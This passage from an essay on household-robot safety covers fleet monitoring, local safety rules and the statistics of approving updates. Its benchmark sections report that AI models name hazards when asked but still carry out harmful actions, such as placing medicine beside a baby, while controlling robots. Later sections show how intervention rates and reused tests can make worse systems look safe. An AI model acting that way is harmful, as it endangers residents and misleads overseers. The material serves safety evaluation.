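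One remedy is to expose the detector to more variety before deployment. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added clutter, new backgrounds and reworded instructions to the runs used to train and calibrate SAFE. On a real arm running π0, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. Raising an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73, because most runs failed. With the related policy π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for raising an alarm in every run. The method covers only the kinds of change that someone thought to include, and it doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

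Other changes don't look unfamiliar. A kitchen looks the same on camera whether the robot's brakes are new or worn, so a monitor has to measure braking directly. When a change is visible, the most useful response may be to ask about it. A robot that detects a walking frame could slow down and ask whether someone new has moved in, giving the family a chance to add a local rule.

### A slow decline across a fleet

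Suppose a family's household robot causes one harmful event in every 10,000 tasks, and wear or retraining gradually doubles that rate. At 20 tasks a day, the family would go from one event every 500 days on average to one every 250, and would be unlikely to notice the change. Over a year, the chance of at least two events is about 17% for the unchanged robot and 43% for the worse one, so even two events wouldn't establish that the robot had become less safe. The family would have to count events for about 12 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

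A maker with 10,000 such robots can monitor 200,000 tasks a day. The same decline would raise the number of harmful events from 20 a day to 40, which an unchanged fleet would reach on fewer than one day in 10,000. The maker could therefore know within a day or two that something was wrong.

That assumes every event gets counted. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a robot records only partial and noisy traces of what happened, so it will miss some events. If the maker hears about one event in ten and the harm doubles, the count goes from two a day to four, which is still detectable within about a week. But if owners also tire of reporting and the share falls to one in twenty, the count stays at two a day.

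The maker also has to compare the count with a fixed reference. If harmful events increase by 1% a week, they double in about 70 weeks, but no single week looks much worse than the one before. Recalibrating a monitor every month on the latest runs could also hide the decline, because the threshold would shift along with the robot's behaviour. The maker can avoid this by keeping the measurements from release for comparison and by regularly repeating the same physical tests, such as a braking check.

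### When only one home gets worse

Pooling works because many robots decline together. If just one robot becomes ten times as dangerous, its family can expect an accident every 50 days, but the fleet's total rises from 20 events a day to 20.018, an increase no statistical method could detect in the total.

Grouping similar robots helps if the maker knows what they have in common. Suppose 100 robots have a new hand camera that doubles their rate of harmful events. The fleet's total rises by only 0.2 a day, but a separate count for those 100 robots would probably reveal the problem in about 45 days. The maker could also group robots by other factors, such as floor type, software version or the age of the children. But if it checks 1,000 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look worse even if nothing has changed.

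Pooling data across homes may not help the maker check a local rule. If one family forbids its robot to carry hot drinks over the play mat, data from the other 9,999 homes provides almost no evidence about whether that robot still obeys. The maker's records might even count each trip across the mat as a successful delivery. The robot has to check this rule in the home, using the family's own safety specification.

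Monitoring can detect a loss of safety sooner if it counts near misses instead of injuries. Suppose the robot comes too close to the mat with a hot drink in one task out of 100, or about once every five days. If that rate doubled, the change would usually show within about 45 days, instead of the 12 years needed when counting injuries. The count should include movements that the policy proposed and the safety filter blocked, because otherwise the filter can hide a decline in the policy. Near misses are a good guide only if they rise and fall with real danger. They can also become more frequent without any change in the robot, for example if the family starts drinking more tea.

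### Human intervention rates

Makers may prefer to count how often a person has to help or stop the robot. This measure suits robots like NEO that sometimes have remote operators, and it can include dangers that no automatic detector recognises. But makers can easily lower the rate without making the robot safer.

Suppose 30 tasks in every 1,000 become dangerous. The monitor calls an operator in 20 of them and also makes 50 unnecessary calls, so there are 70 interventions. The maker then raises the alarm threshold, and the monitor catches only 10 of the dangerous tasks and makes 10 unnecessary calls. The number of dangerous tasks that nobody interrupts has doubled from 10 to 20, but the intervention rate has fallen from 7% to 2%, which the maker could advertise as an improvement.

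Unlogged help has a similar effect. A father who turns the pan handle inward himself, or picks up a toy before the robot reaches it, has intervened without pressing a button. The rate also falls if the maker withdraws the most difficult chores, or if an entire hour of supervision by an operator counts as one intervention. A useful figure would therefore come with the alarm threshold, the mix of chores and a definition of help. The maker could also review a random sample of runs with no logged intervention. Reviewing one task in 200 would mean 1,000 recordings a day across the fleet. At the original accident rate, these would contain a harmful event only about once every ten days, but they would reveal common problems such as unlogged help.

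Makers of home robots do not seem to have published intervention rates or injury counts from customers' homes. Even the published results of Figure's trial in 30 rented homes don't separate safety interventions from other failures. Much of the public evidence about accidents is informal. The CMU Robotics Institute mentions popular online videos of humanoids falling over, running into barriers and, in one case, accidentally kicking a child, who was not seriously hurt. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from such videos without knowing how many hours the robots worked. The AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents may eventually produce better records in Europe, once they extend to machinery.

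### Video from inside the home

False alarms also reduce privacy if the robot sends the maker a video clip with each one. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the fleet of 10,000 robots would send about 10,000 clips of ordinary life every day, compared with at most 20 of harmful events. Most would show families in their kitchens and bedrooms, along with visitors who never agreed to be recorded. Sentinel's cloud-based check is more intrusive, because it sends video to an outside model while the robot works, even when nothing has gone wrong.

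Much of this video isn't needed to detect a decline. VLA-TuG and Progress Probes are small enough to run alongside the policy, so the robot could calculate scores in the home and send only daily totals of tasks, alarms, near misses and interventions. The maker could still see events rise from 20 to 40. These totals reveal much less than video, though they can still show when people are at home. A local rule about someone's medicine cabinet reveals more than the totals do.

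Repairing a fault requires more than totals, because an engineer can't tell from a total that the robot keeps catching bag straps. The robot could store recent video clips in the home for a limited time and ask the owner before sending one to the maker. Some owners will refuse, and their homes may differ from the rest, for example because they have small children. The maker would then have less video from some of the homes where it most needs to understand what went wrong.

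## How much of a home's safety can be specified in advance?

A monitor can count near misses only if someone has defined a near miss. Safety filters, training penalties and release tests also need definitions of what is unsafe, so they all depend on how much of a family's safety specification the maker can write before delivery.

One answer is that the maker can specify nearly every important safety rule in advance. A robot should never press on anyone hard enough to injure them, never walk into people, and never leave a knife or a hot pan within a small child's reach. Families have no good reason to differ on these rules, and a maker can test them once for all the robots it sells. Injury statistics give this answer some support. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites National Safety Council figures showing that more than half of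 preventable deaths in the United States typically happen at home. The leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning, a list short enough for a maker to work through.

The other answer is that safety depends on who lives in the home, what they own and how they move. A laundry basket that a healthy adult steps around can trip someone who uses a walking frame. Even the rule "keep clear of people" can be wrong. If an unsteady man reaches for a robot that uses the barrier function described earlier, the robot will back away and he may fall.

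### Rules and the facts they depend on

Much of this disagreement disappears if designers separate a rule from the facts a robot needs to apply it. The table separates the two in four examples.

| Case | What the maker can write before delivery | What the robot has to find out in the home |
|---|---|---|
| An infant | Keep blades, heat, medicine and small objects out of reach | Where the infant is, and how far she can reach this month |
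| An oxygen cylinder | Keep flames and hot surfaces away from the cylinder and its tubing | Whether anyone uses oxygen, and where the tubing runs today |
| A person with dementia | Don't leave cleaning fluid beside food or drink | What this person can still do safely alone |
| An heirloom | Handle fragile things carefully | Which chipped bowl belonged to a great-grandmother |

The infant rule can be installed in every robot, because it has no effect in a home without an infant. The maker can predict which types of household need the oxygen and dementia rules, so it can test those rules in advance and switch them on based on the owner's answers to a few questions at set-up. Only the family knows that the bowl matters to them. A camera can show that it is old and chipped, which might lead a robot to treat it as the least valuable thing on the shelf.

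Ten yes-or-no questions about infants, pets, oxygen and so on distinguish 1,024 kinds of household. If each yes brings its own set of safety rules, a maker could test the ten sets separately, and perhaps all 45 pairs, but not every combination. Testing pairs matters because two sets of rules can conflict. In one injury report that Jindal and colleagues use, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A high shelf would keep the pills away from him, but she needs them within reach and might climb on a chair to get them.

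A robot could discover some of a home's hazards for itself. In *HomeSafeBench* (2025), an AI agent explores a simulated home and reports hazards in five categories, one of which is dangerous items within easy reach of a child. A home robot could make a similar tour on its first day and repeat it every few months as the child grows. It might find the bleach under the sink, but it wouldn't be able to tell that an object is an heirloom.

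### Do models recognise hazards without a rule?

A robot's maker would have less to specify in advance if the AI models that plan the robot's actions already recognised ordinary hazards. They usually do when prompted. Jindal and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, from injury reports collected by about 100 US hospitals. Given a written scene, three leading models of 2025 picked the most likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate at judging how a proposed action would change the risk, and the best scored 74%.

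A model that recognises a hazard when questioned may still ignore it while controlling a robot. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both recognition and control on the same scenes. They collected 57 candidate hazards from British housing guidance, an international guide to child safety and home-insurance surveys. They kept 17 after merging duplicates and dropping those that a robot arm couldn't cause or their simulator couldn't represent. From these they built 91 tabletop scenes in which following the instruction causes harm. In one, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. None of the tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should decline them.

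The table shows results for a flagship model and a cheaper model from each of three developers. In the remaining episodes, the model failed without causing harm.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger while acting | Caused harm while acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
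| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.7% | 10.6% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |

GPT-6 Luna recognised nearly all the dangers when asked, but caused harm in almost two thirds of episodes. This matters in practice because Chang and colleagues expect developers to choose faster, cheaper models like it for robots. Across all twelve models they tested, the model's notes mentioned neither the victim nor the hazard in about half of the harmful episodes. Adding a reminder to the instructions that the people and animals were living beings reduced the share of episodes with harm from 37.4% to 30.4%.

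The models did worst on poisoning. They put medicine or cleaning products next to food, or within reach of a baby or kitten, in 61.1% of those episodes, and refused in only 6.7%. Such a placement, like a pan handle left over the edge of the hob, injures nobody at the time. Claude Fable 5.2 once took care to stay "clear of the baby" while placing medicine beside it, so it was cautious about contact but not about poisoning.

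Vision-language-action models almost never declined. Training π0.5 on harmless demonstrations made it more capable but also raised its harm rate from 19.0% to 34.6%. Chen and colleagues found much the same with their pairs of safe and dangerous tasks.

Physical robots show the same gap. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a model controlling a low-cost arm attempted the hazardous task in all 15 trials. It carried out the harm in four and failed in the rest because it had trouble handling the objects. When asked about the same tasks in text, it named the harm and the potential victim every time. Of the 44 cautious remarks it made while acting, 42 concerned its own movements, such as lifting the gripper to avoid dragging a blade. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested seven models on five unsafe tasks, partly on a real two-armed robot, and also concluded that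 refusal does not persist when models control robots.

Models have probably improved since the 2024 household benchmark SafeAgentBench, where they rejected only 5 to 10% of hazardous instructions, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). SafeAgentBench's tasks differ from those of Chang and colleagues, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The same review describes IS-Bench (2025), which checks whether agents take precautions in the right order across 161 household scenarios. Prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer on IS-Bench, but they completed fewer tasks.

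These results weaken the case for relying on a model's common sense, but they don't show that a common core is impossible to write. Chang and colleagues detected harm with simple checks on the simulator's state, such as whether two bodies touched or an object rested on a burner. The checks agreed with human observers in 98 of 100 sampled episodes. A safety filter could use similar checks, but a real robot would have to infer the state from its cameras instead of reading it from a simulator.

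### The latest ASIMOV benchmark

In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for models that direct a robot's vision-language-action model (VLA). According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether the directing model refuses tasks that break operating limits, stops the robot when hardware fails or someone comes too close, keeps the VLA from attempting tasks it is unlikely to manage, and asks for human help when an instruction or scene is unclear. The launch announcement, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), gives no scores for the benchmark.

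*Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), an article for a software company, reproduces Google DeepMind's figures for its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on two other safety tests. The model scored 97.9% for following safety instructions and 93.0% on a test of human proximity at one metre. Its predecessor, released in April, scored 47.2% and 51.1%. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear.

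This is a large improvement in a few months, but 93% is too low for a robot's only protection against hitting someone. If every error were a missed person, the robot would overlook seven approaches in 100. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that its models' ability to stop for people is not a guaranteed, safety-rated system. A robot maker would therefore need a separate filter even for a rule as basic as not walking into people.

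High scores on these benchmarks are also weak evidence that a robot can handle local rules. Jindal and colleagues discarded scenarios on which their human raters disagreed too much, and Chang and colleagues' three annotators agreed on all 376 combinations of scene and instruction. Using cases that people agree on is sensible, because a benchmark needs correct answers, but it leaves out most of the cases in which families differ.

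Some newer benchmarks come closer to testing local knowledge. The RoboRisk tests in *LEASH* (2026) include sequences that require a robot to use its memory to avoid a risk. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) distinguishes refusing a request from adding safety conditions, asking a question or calling for human help. Asking may be the right response to an unfamiliar old bowl. A direct test of local knowledge would show a robot the same bowl on the same shelf in two homes, where one family has said that the bowl is precious and the other uses it for the dog. The robot should pass only if it treats the two bowls differently.

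### Lee's argument that safety is relational

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that even a complete list of objects and residents would leave something out, because safety depends on the robot and the person together. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (May 2026), Lee points out that a robot changes what people do, and their reactions change what it perceives and does next.

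Suppose a robot is about to cross a hallway behind a woman who is walking at 1 metre per second. It predicts that she will be out of the way in one second and sets off. She hears it, is startled and stops in its path. The robot's prediction would have been correct if it had stayed still. A test with people who ignored the robot would have missed this problem.

Lee's second point is that children, visitors, pets and older people with changing abilities are a normal part of a home, so a robot that is safe only around healthy adults isn't really a domestic robot. Someone still has to decide whose way of walking sets the baseline and how much risk is acceptable. Lee calls these decisions value judgements and wants standards committees to make them openly. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, but the groups writing the standard do not systematically include them.

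Lee complains that the draft of ISO 13482 recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour but provides no binding criteria or test methods for those that arise between people and robots. The draft does contain some tests, as the braking example mentioned earlier shows. Lee also objects to the lack of enforcement, but enforcement is mainly a job for laws such as the EU's machinery regulation, not for a technical standard.

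The missing tests seem possible to write. Testers could stage the same doorway encounter with volunteers who walk at different speeds, stop suddenly, step back or take hold of the robot's arm. They should report each group separately, because an overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose 50 of 1,000 encounters involve someone with a walking frame, and the robot fails in 10% of those but in only 0.1% of the others. The overall failure rate is then about 0.6%.

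A working group on interaction standards for humanoids has started work on part of this, including how close a robot should come and when it may touch someone. In its call for participants, HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, the group asks particularly for experts in human behaviour and robotics. The work needs that expertise, but it also needs the experience of someone who has to get past the robot with a walking frame.

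### What residents want

There is little direct evidence of how members of one household disagree about a robot's safety rules. Few of the studies Sárosi reviewed dealt with ethical and social questions, although those that did found that users' trust and sense of safety mattered. No published long home trial of a humanoid seems to have recorded both accidents and residents' disagreements.

The closest evidence on this question is one person's account. *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026) summarises a talk by the historian Emily Kate Genatowski, who lived with a Unitree G1 humanoid for a year. The robot could detect obstacles, but it also gestured, and over the year she lost cups, vases and all her wine glasses. When she tried to add the robot to her insurance, the company thought the call was a joke.

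Some of her friends wanted the robot at their parties, while others didn't want it anywhere near them. She learned to keep it away from schools, churches and homes with small children. People could also endanger the robot. One older man tried to pull its arm off while pretending to give it a firm handshake. One enthusiast's year shows that visitors and neighbours have views on somebody else's robot, but not how common such conflicts are.

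### Who may set or relax a rule

When people disagree, the robot needs a way to determine whose rule applies. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but doesn't address what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. Recording who set each rule, as Tsai and colleagues suggest, would help, but designers would still have to decide how much authority each person has.

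A reasonable starting point is to let people ask for more protection for themselves and to let only the person at risk accept less. A visitor who wants the robot to stay two metres away shouldn't need the owner's password. However, the visitor shouldn't be able to let it carry tea over the baby's play mat. A grandfather may choose a hotter bath for himself, but not for his grandson. A professional carer might decide where the robot puts medicines without gaining control over the rest of the house.

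This principle works badly when the person at risk can't judge the risk. Suppose a woman with dementia asks the robot to open the front door at three in the morning, and her son has told it not to. She may be about to get lost in the cold, or she may just want some air in her own garden. A court order or power of attorney might give the son authority over some decisions, but perhaps not this one, and the robot would need a reliable way to determine which decisions are his.

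Her case also shows a limit to the earlier argument that tightening a rule should be easy. Unlike a ban on carrying tea over a mat, a ban on opening the door restricts a person and not just the robot. A controlling partner could use the same setting to stop a robot from fetching someone's phone. Rules that limit what a resident can do should therefore need stronger justification, and the resident should be able to see and challenge them.

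The maker has more power than anyone in the home, because it can change the rules for every customer with one update. Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026) quotes the law professor Ryan Calo's warning that the problem with any technology in the home is that "someone else designed and controls it". The maker may still leave responsibility for safety to others. Utomo found that Google's documentation makes developers responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe. If a home-robot maker passed a similar condition on to families, they would be responsible for the safety of the robot's surroundings even though the maker controlled its rules.

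### A fixed floor with local rules above it

The obvious compromise is for the maker to set a fixed minimum, or floor, and for each home to add stricter rules. If *F* is the set of actions the floor allows, and *L*₁ to *L*ₙ are the sets allowed by the local rules, the robot may choose only from

*F* ∩ *L*₁ ∩ *L*₂ ∩ … ∩ *L*ₙ,

which contains the actions that every rule permits. Rachman and colleagues begin their essay with someone asking a robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty". The maker might cap the water at 44°C, and the parents might set 37°C for the baby. No local rule could raise the cap.

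Every robot should have the safety rules for infants, medical oxygen and dementia from the start, even if the owner reports none of these at set-up. A couple without children may have a baby niece who visits. The robot can leave the infant rules inactive until it sees a child or someone tells it that one is coming, but they should already be installed, because the child could reach the hob while the robot waits for a download.

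Adding stricter rules can't help when the safety floor is wrong for someone. The unsteady man needs to take hold of the robot's arm, and a floor that forbids contact would prevent this. The maker could offer a tested support mode, with its own limits on force and speed, that he or his carer could switch on. The family would then choose between two tested floors instead of weakening one, but this works only if the maker anticipated the need.

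The compromise also fails when the rules together leave no acceptable action. The son forbids the robot to open the front door at night, and the floor requires it never to block an exit during a fire. The floor should take priority when the smoke alarm sounds, but if burnt toast set off the alarm, opening the door would let his mother wander into the street. If the son is at home, the robot could wake him and stay beside her.

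Other disagreements are about choices that the safety floor permits. The woman with dementia has made her own tea every morning for fifty years, and she still does it safely on most days. Her son wants the robot to keep the kettle from her, while her carer thinks that making tea is good for her. A temperature limit or a ban on open flames doesn't settle this. The family could agree that the robot should stand nearby and help only if she seems confused, but they would have to revisit the agreement as her condition changed.

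## What evidence should an update need before release?

Agreeing on a family's safety rules is of little use if the next update makes the robot break them. In their survey of self-improving robots, Zhou and colleagues split the approval of an update into two decisions. Accepting an update means keeping it as the starting point for later training. Releasing it means letting robots use it in physical operation, under stated conditions and safeguards.

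Suppose version 13 no longer catches bag straps, but nobody has tested it near stairs. The maker could accept it as the starting point for version 14 and release it only to a test kitchen or to homes on one floor. Release can also come before acceptance, because the maker needs permission to run physical trials of a version it may later discard. A better score on chores is a good reason to accept version 13, but release requires evidence about the complete robot in the conditions where it will work.

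### Which evidence survives a change

A safety result holds only as long as its assumptions do. When version 12 stopped for the child-sized dummy in all 500 staged encounters, the result depended on the policy, but also on the camera, the brakes and the weight of the robot's hands. If an update changes any of these, the maker has to make specific checks before relying on the old result. The table applies Zhou and colleagues' general advice to four changes in a home robot. (A camera encoder is the software that converts images into the numbers that the policy uses.)

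| Change | What may no longer be true | Checks before release |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | The robot still turns pan handles inward and waits at doorways | Staged hazards from old and new chores, counting dangerous movements that the policy proposes as well as those the robot makes |
| New camera encoder | The policy and monitor respond to a scene as they did before | Errors in the estimated distance to people, in bright and dim rooms, and the monitor's alarm threshold |
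| New monitor | Alarms come early enough for the robot to stop safely | Missed hazards, and the time from alarm to standstill |
| New gripper | The safety filter uses the right size and weight for the hand | Reach, grip force, and stopping distance with a full load |

The maker has to test every combination of parts that it will install, because changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The robot in the earlier braking example walks at 1.2 metres per second, needs 24 centimetres to stop and has a margin of 30. A new encoder that takes 40 milliseconds longer adds 4.8 centimetres, for a total of 28.8. A heavier gripper that cuts the robot's braking from 3 to 2.7 metres per second squared raises the stopping distance to 26.7 centimetres on its own. A robot with both changes needs 31.5 centimetres and can hit someone. A fleet with two kinds of camera and three kinds of gripper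 has six combinations to test.

Repeating every test after every change would be slow, and physical tests carry risks. Zhou and colleagues suggest identifying which assumptions a change affects, reusing the evidence that doesn't depend on them, and focusing new trials on the affected assumptions. This could work well for a new monitor, which doesn't change the policy's weights. It is much harder for a VLA retrained as a single network, because any of its behaviour may have changed. A proof like the one Anisimov and colleagues devised for grid games could carry evidence about old tasks over to a new policy, but such proofs don't yet work for a network that large.

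### Tests that can return "no solution"

A release test should reject an update when the evidence for it is weak. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built this rule into a learning algorithm. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded runs to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it. The test uses separate runs because a search through many policies will find some that did well on the first set by luck. From the test runs, the algorithm calculates a lower bound on the candidate's average performance. In the paper's experiments, the chance that this bound was too high was at most 5%. If the bound reaches a chosen minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy stays in use.

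The candidate has not run yet, so the algorithm estimates its performance by reweighting runs of the old policy. Suppose the old policy waited at doorways 80% of the time and the candidate would wait 40% of the time. Each recorded wait then counts half (0.4/0.8), and each failure to wait counts three times (0.6/0.2). A run's weight is the product of these ratios across all its decisions. A hundred decisions with a ratio of 1.1 each would give a run a weight of nearly 14,000, so a few runs could dominate the estimate.

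The algorithm worked on a small grid world, online advertising and a simulated car on a hill. For the car, the strictest version needed 400 to 900 runs, depending on how it chose the candidate. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a similar rule for driving, replacing the current policy only if the lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's performance. A home robot makes many more decisions in one chore than the car on the hill does, so its maker would mostly have to test candidates in new physical runs.

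Average performance is also the wrong measure for a home robot, which can clear more plates by no longer waiting for people. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, therefore let the user define unwanted behaviour separately. In their Seldonian framework, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, the user supplies a function *g* that is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated error δ. An algorithm *a* that learns from data *D* must satisfy

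Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

For a robot working at a hob, *g* could be the share of encounters in which it leaves a pan handle within a toddler's reach, minus 0.1%. With δ = 0.05, the probability that the algorithm returns a policy exceeding the 0.1% limit must be at most 5%. If the algorithm can't meet that requirement with the available data, it returns no solution.

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it improved on the original doses with one to five months of data.

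That test compared each new policy with the original one. If a maker did the same, an update that made a dangerous robot only slightly less dangerous would pass, so a home robot also needs an absolute limit like the 0.1% above. The framework also cannot protect against a hazard that nobody put into *g*. And a "no solution" result leaves the robot pulling over chairs until the maker has enough evidence to release the repair.

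### How many trials a safety claim takes

Suppose the maker wants to show that version 13 leaves a handle within reach in fewer than 0.1% of staged encounters with a toddler-sized dummy. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of *n* encounters without a violation would be 0.999 to the power of *n*. This falls to 5% at *n* = 2,995, so the maker needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation to support the claim at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, version 12's 500 encounters without a violation show only that its violation rate is below about 0.6%.

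Robotics researchers usually work with far fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number on hardware at 10 to 60. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a team at the Toyota Research Institute that runs 50 trials per task and condition, and quotes the team's warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". Fifty trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 5.8%. *ROBOGATE* (2026) proposes a release test with five thresholds, one of which is zero collisions. If the test ran only 20 trials, zero collisions would still be compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 14%.

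A test that allows one violation needs about 4,700 trials, and the maker has to set that number before testing starts. If it plans 3,000 trials, sees one violation and then extends the test to 4,700, a robot exactly at the 0.1% limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Snyder and colleagues' method corrects for checking results during the test, and it reduced the trials needed to compare two policies by up to 70%. But under any stopping rule, supporting the 0.1% claim at 95% confidence takes at least about 3,000 trials without a violation.

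These calculations assume that the trials are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns that jobs within one run depend on what earlier jobs left behind, so counting them separately understates the uncertainty. If the maker stages 3,000 encounters in 100 sessions, and keeps the same pan and lighting throughout each session, the encounters may in the worst case count as only 100 independent trials, which would support a limit of 3%.

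The trials also take time. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a robot made about 1.5 attempts a minute under the better of two practice rules, and spent about a quarter of its time on homing and detection. At that pace, 3,000 trials would take about 33 hours. Trials that require staging a hob, a pan and a dummy would be slower. At five minutes per trial, 3,000 would take 250 hours for one hazard.

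### Risk over 60 updates

A robot with monthly updates receives 60 in five years. If each has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a violation in a given home, the chance that at least one does is no more than

60 × 0.1% = 6%.

This is the union bound. The chance of at least one of several events can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, even if the events are related. If the events were independent and each had exactly a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one would be 5.8%. Across 10,000 homes, the bound allows violations in up to 600 on average. Zhou and colleagues stress that each figure in the sum must still be valid when the maker uses it.

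A 0.1% risk per trial can add up to a much higher risk per update. Suppose a toddler approaches the hob 30 times a month while the robot is cooking, and the robot leaves a handle within reach in 0.1% of these encounters. The chance of at least one violation is then about 3% in a month and 83% in five years. Keeping the monthly risk to 0.1% would require a rate of about 0.0033% per encounter, and demonstrating that rate would take about 90,000 trials without a violation.

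Repeated testing also gives unsafe versions more chances to pass. A version exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If all 60 versions were at the limit, there would be a 95% chance that at least one passed. The maker can keep the chance of any such mistake over the robot's life to 5% by allowing each test one-sixtieth of that chance. Each update then needs about 7,100 clean trials, or about 425,000 over five years for one hazard. Quarterly updates would reduce the total to about 120,000, which favours fewer releases, although known faults would last longer. The extra trials only make the maker more confident that each version is below the limit. If every version's rate were just under 0.1% per encounter, the family would still face a five-year risk of about 83%.

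*Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) states that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over *k* rounds of updates is at most *k*δ. This corrects the original paper, which gave a bound of 2δ for any number of rounds. With δ at 5% and 60 rounds, the corrected bound is 300%, which provides no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

### Why a used test set is weaker evidence

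Testing every update on the same scenes saves the maker work but can hide faults. If engineers learn that version 13 failed with the red pan, they may fix the robot's behaviour with that pan and leave the same fault with other pans. Version 14 would then pass the test without being much safer.

Reusing the same test data can lead engineers to approve a worse model, even if they learn only whether each version passed. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tried to exploit these pass-or-fail results. The developer made 50 changes to a prediction model and tested each on the same 100 examples. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. With an ordinary test each time, the developer had a 75% chance of approving at least one worse model. By the end, the tests indicated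 an improvement although the model's true performance had fallen.

Old scenes are still useful for finding faults, since any version that fails on them has a problem. For the final decision, the maker can use fresh scenes or reuse the old ones under a stricter standard. Sixty pass-or-fail results can occur in about 2⁶⁰ sequences, and at the 0.1% limit, a standard strict enough to allow for all of them requires about 44,600 clean examples. If software can run the test, such as checking whether a person detector misses anyone, one set of recordings of that size could serve all 60 updates. In physical trials, the maker would have to stage all 44,600 scenes again for every update, whereas 7,100 fresh scenes per update would be enough.

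Feng, Pennello and colleagues also developed less wasteful corrections. In another simulation, where most changes were improvements, the best of these approved 5.5 updates on average, compared with 2 for the standard correction. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for controlling errors over repeated tests assume that conditions stay the same. Once a baby learned to crawl, scenes recorded earlier would no longer meet that assumption.

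### Retesting old conditions

The regression tests described earlier should include hazards that have been absent from a home for months, because a toddler who last visited at Christmas may visit again.

Comparing each update only with the previous version can hide a gradual decline. Suppose a robot turns pan handles inward 99% of the time, and the maker approves any update that lowers this rate by no more than half a percentage point. After twelve updates, the rate could be 93%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) reproduced it in simulated medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Their remedy was to compare each candidate with every version approved so far. Comparing candidates only with the first version also worked poorly, because later improvements could be lost.

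A fair comparison runs the old and new versions on equally worn robots, in random order, with testers who don't know which is which. Small differences take many trials to detect. According to *Physical AI*, telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy.

### What simulation can and can't replace

Simulation can greatly reduce the number of physical trials. A maker with 20 candidate versions can test each in thousands of simulated kitchens and run physical trials only on the best one, which saves 19 rounds of 7,100 physical trials each. A learned world model can screen candidates in the same way.

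More simulated trials reduce statistical uncertainty but don't correct errors in the simulator. If every simulated floor is dry, a million successful runs provide no evidence about wet floors. A world model may also fail in the same situations as the policy. If neither was trained on scenes with a toddler at the hob, the model may predict a safe outcome just where the policy is most dangerous. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulation alone can't establish that a physical robot is safe.

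Physical trials also show how accurate the simulator is. If it predicts violations in 1% of staged encounters and the real robot has them in 4%, the simulator underestimates the risk. Snyder and colleagues cite statistical methods that combine a few hardware trials with many simulated ones, but these methods don't address comparisons between two policies.

### Who should judge the update

The maker knows the robot best and has the recordings and test sites, but it also profits from releasing new versions. Feng, Emerson and Simon note that manufacturers have used changes without real benefit to hinder competitors, extend patents and sell products as new and improved. The maker can add credibility to its judgement by publishing the hazards, the number of trials and the pass mark before testing begins.

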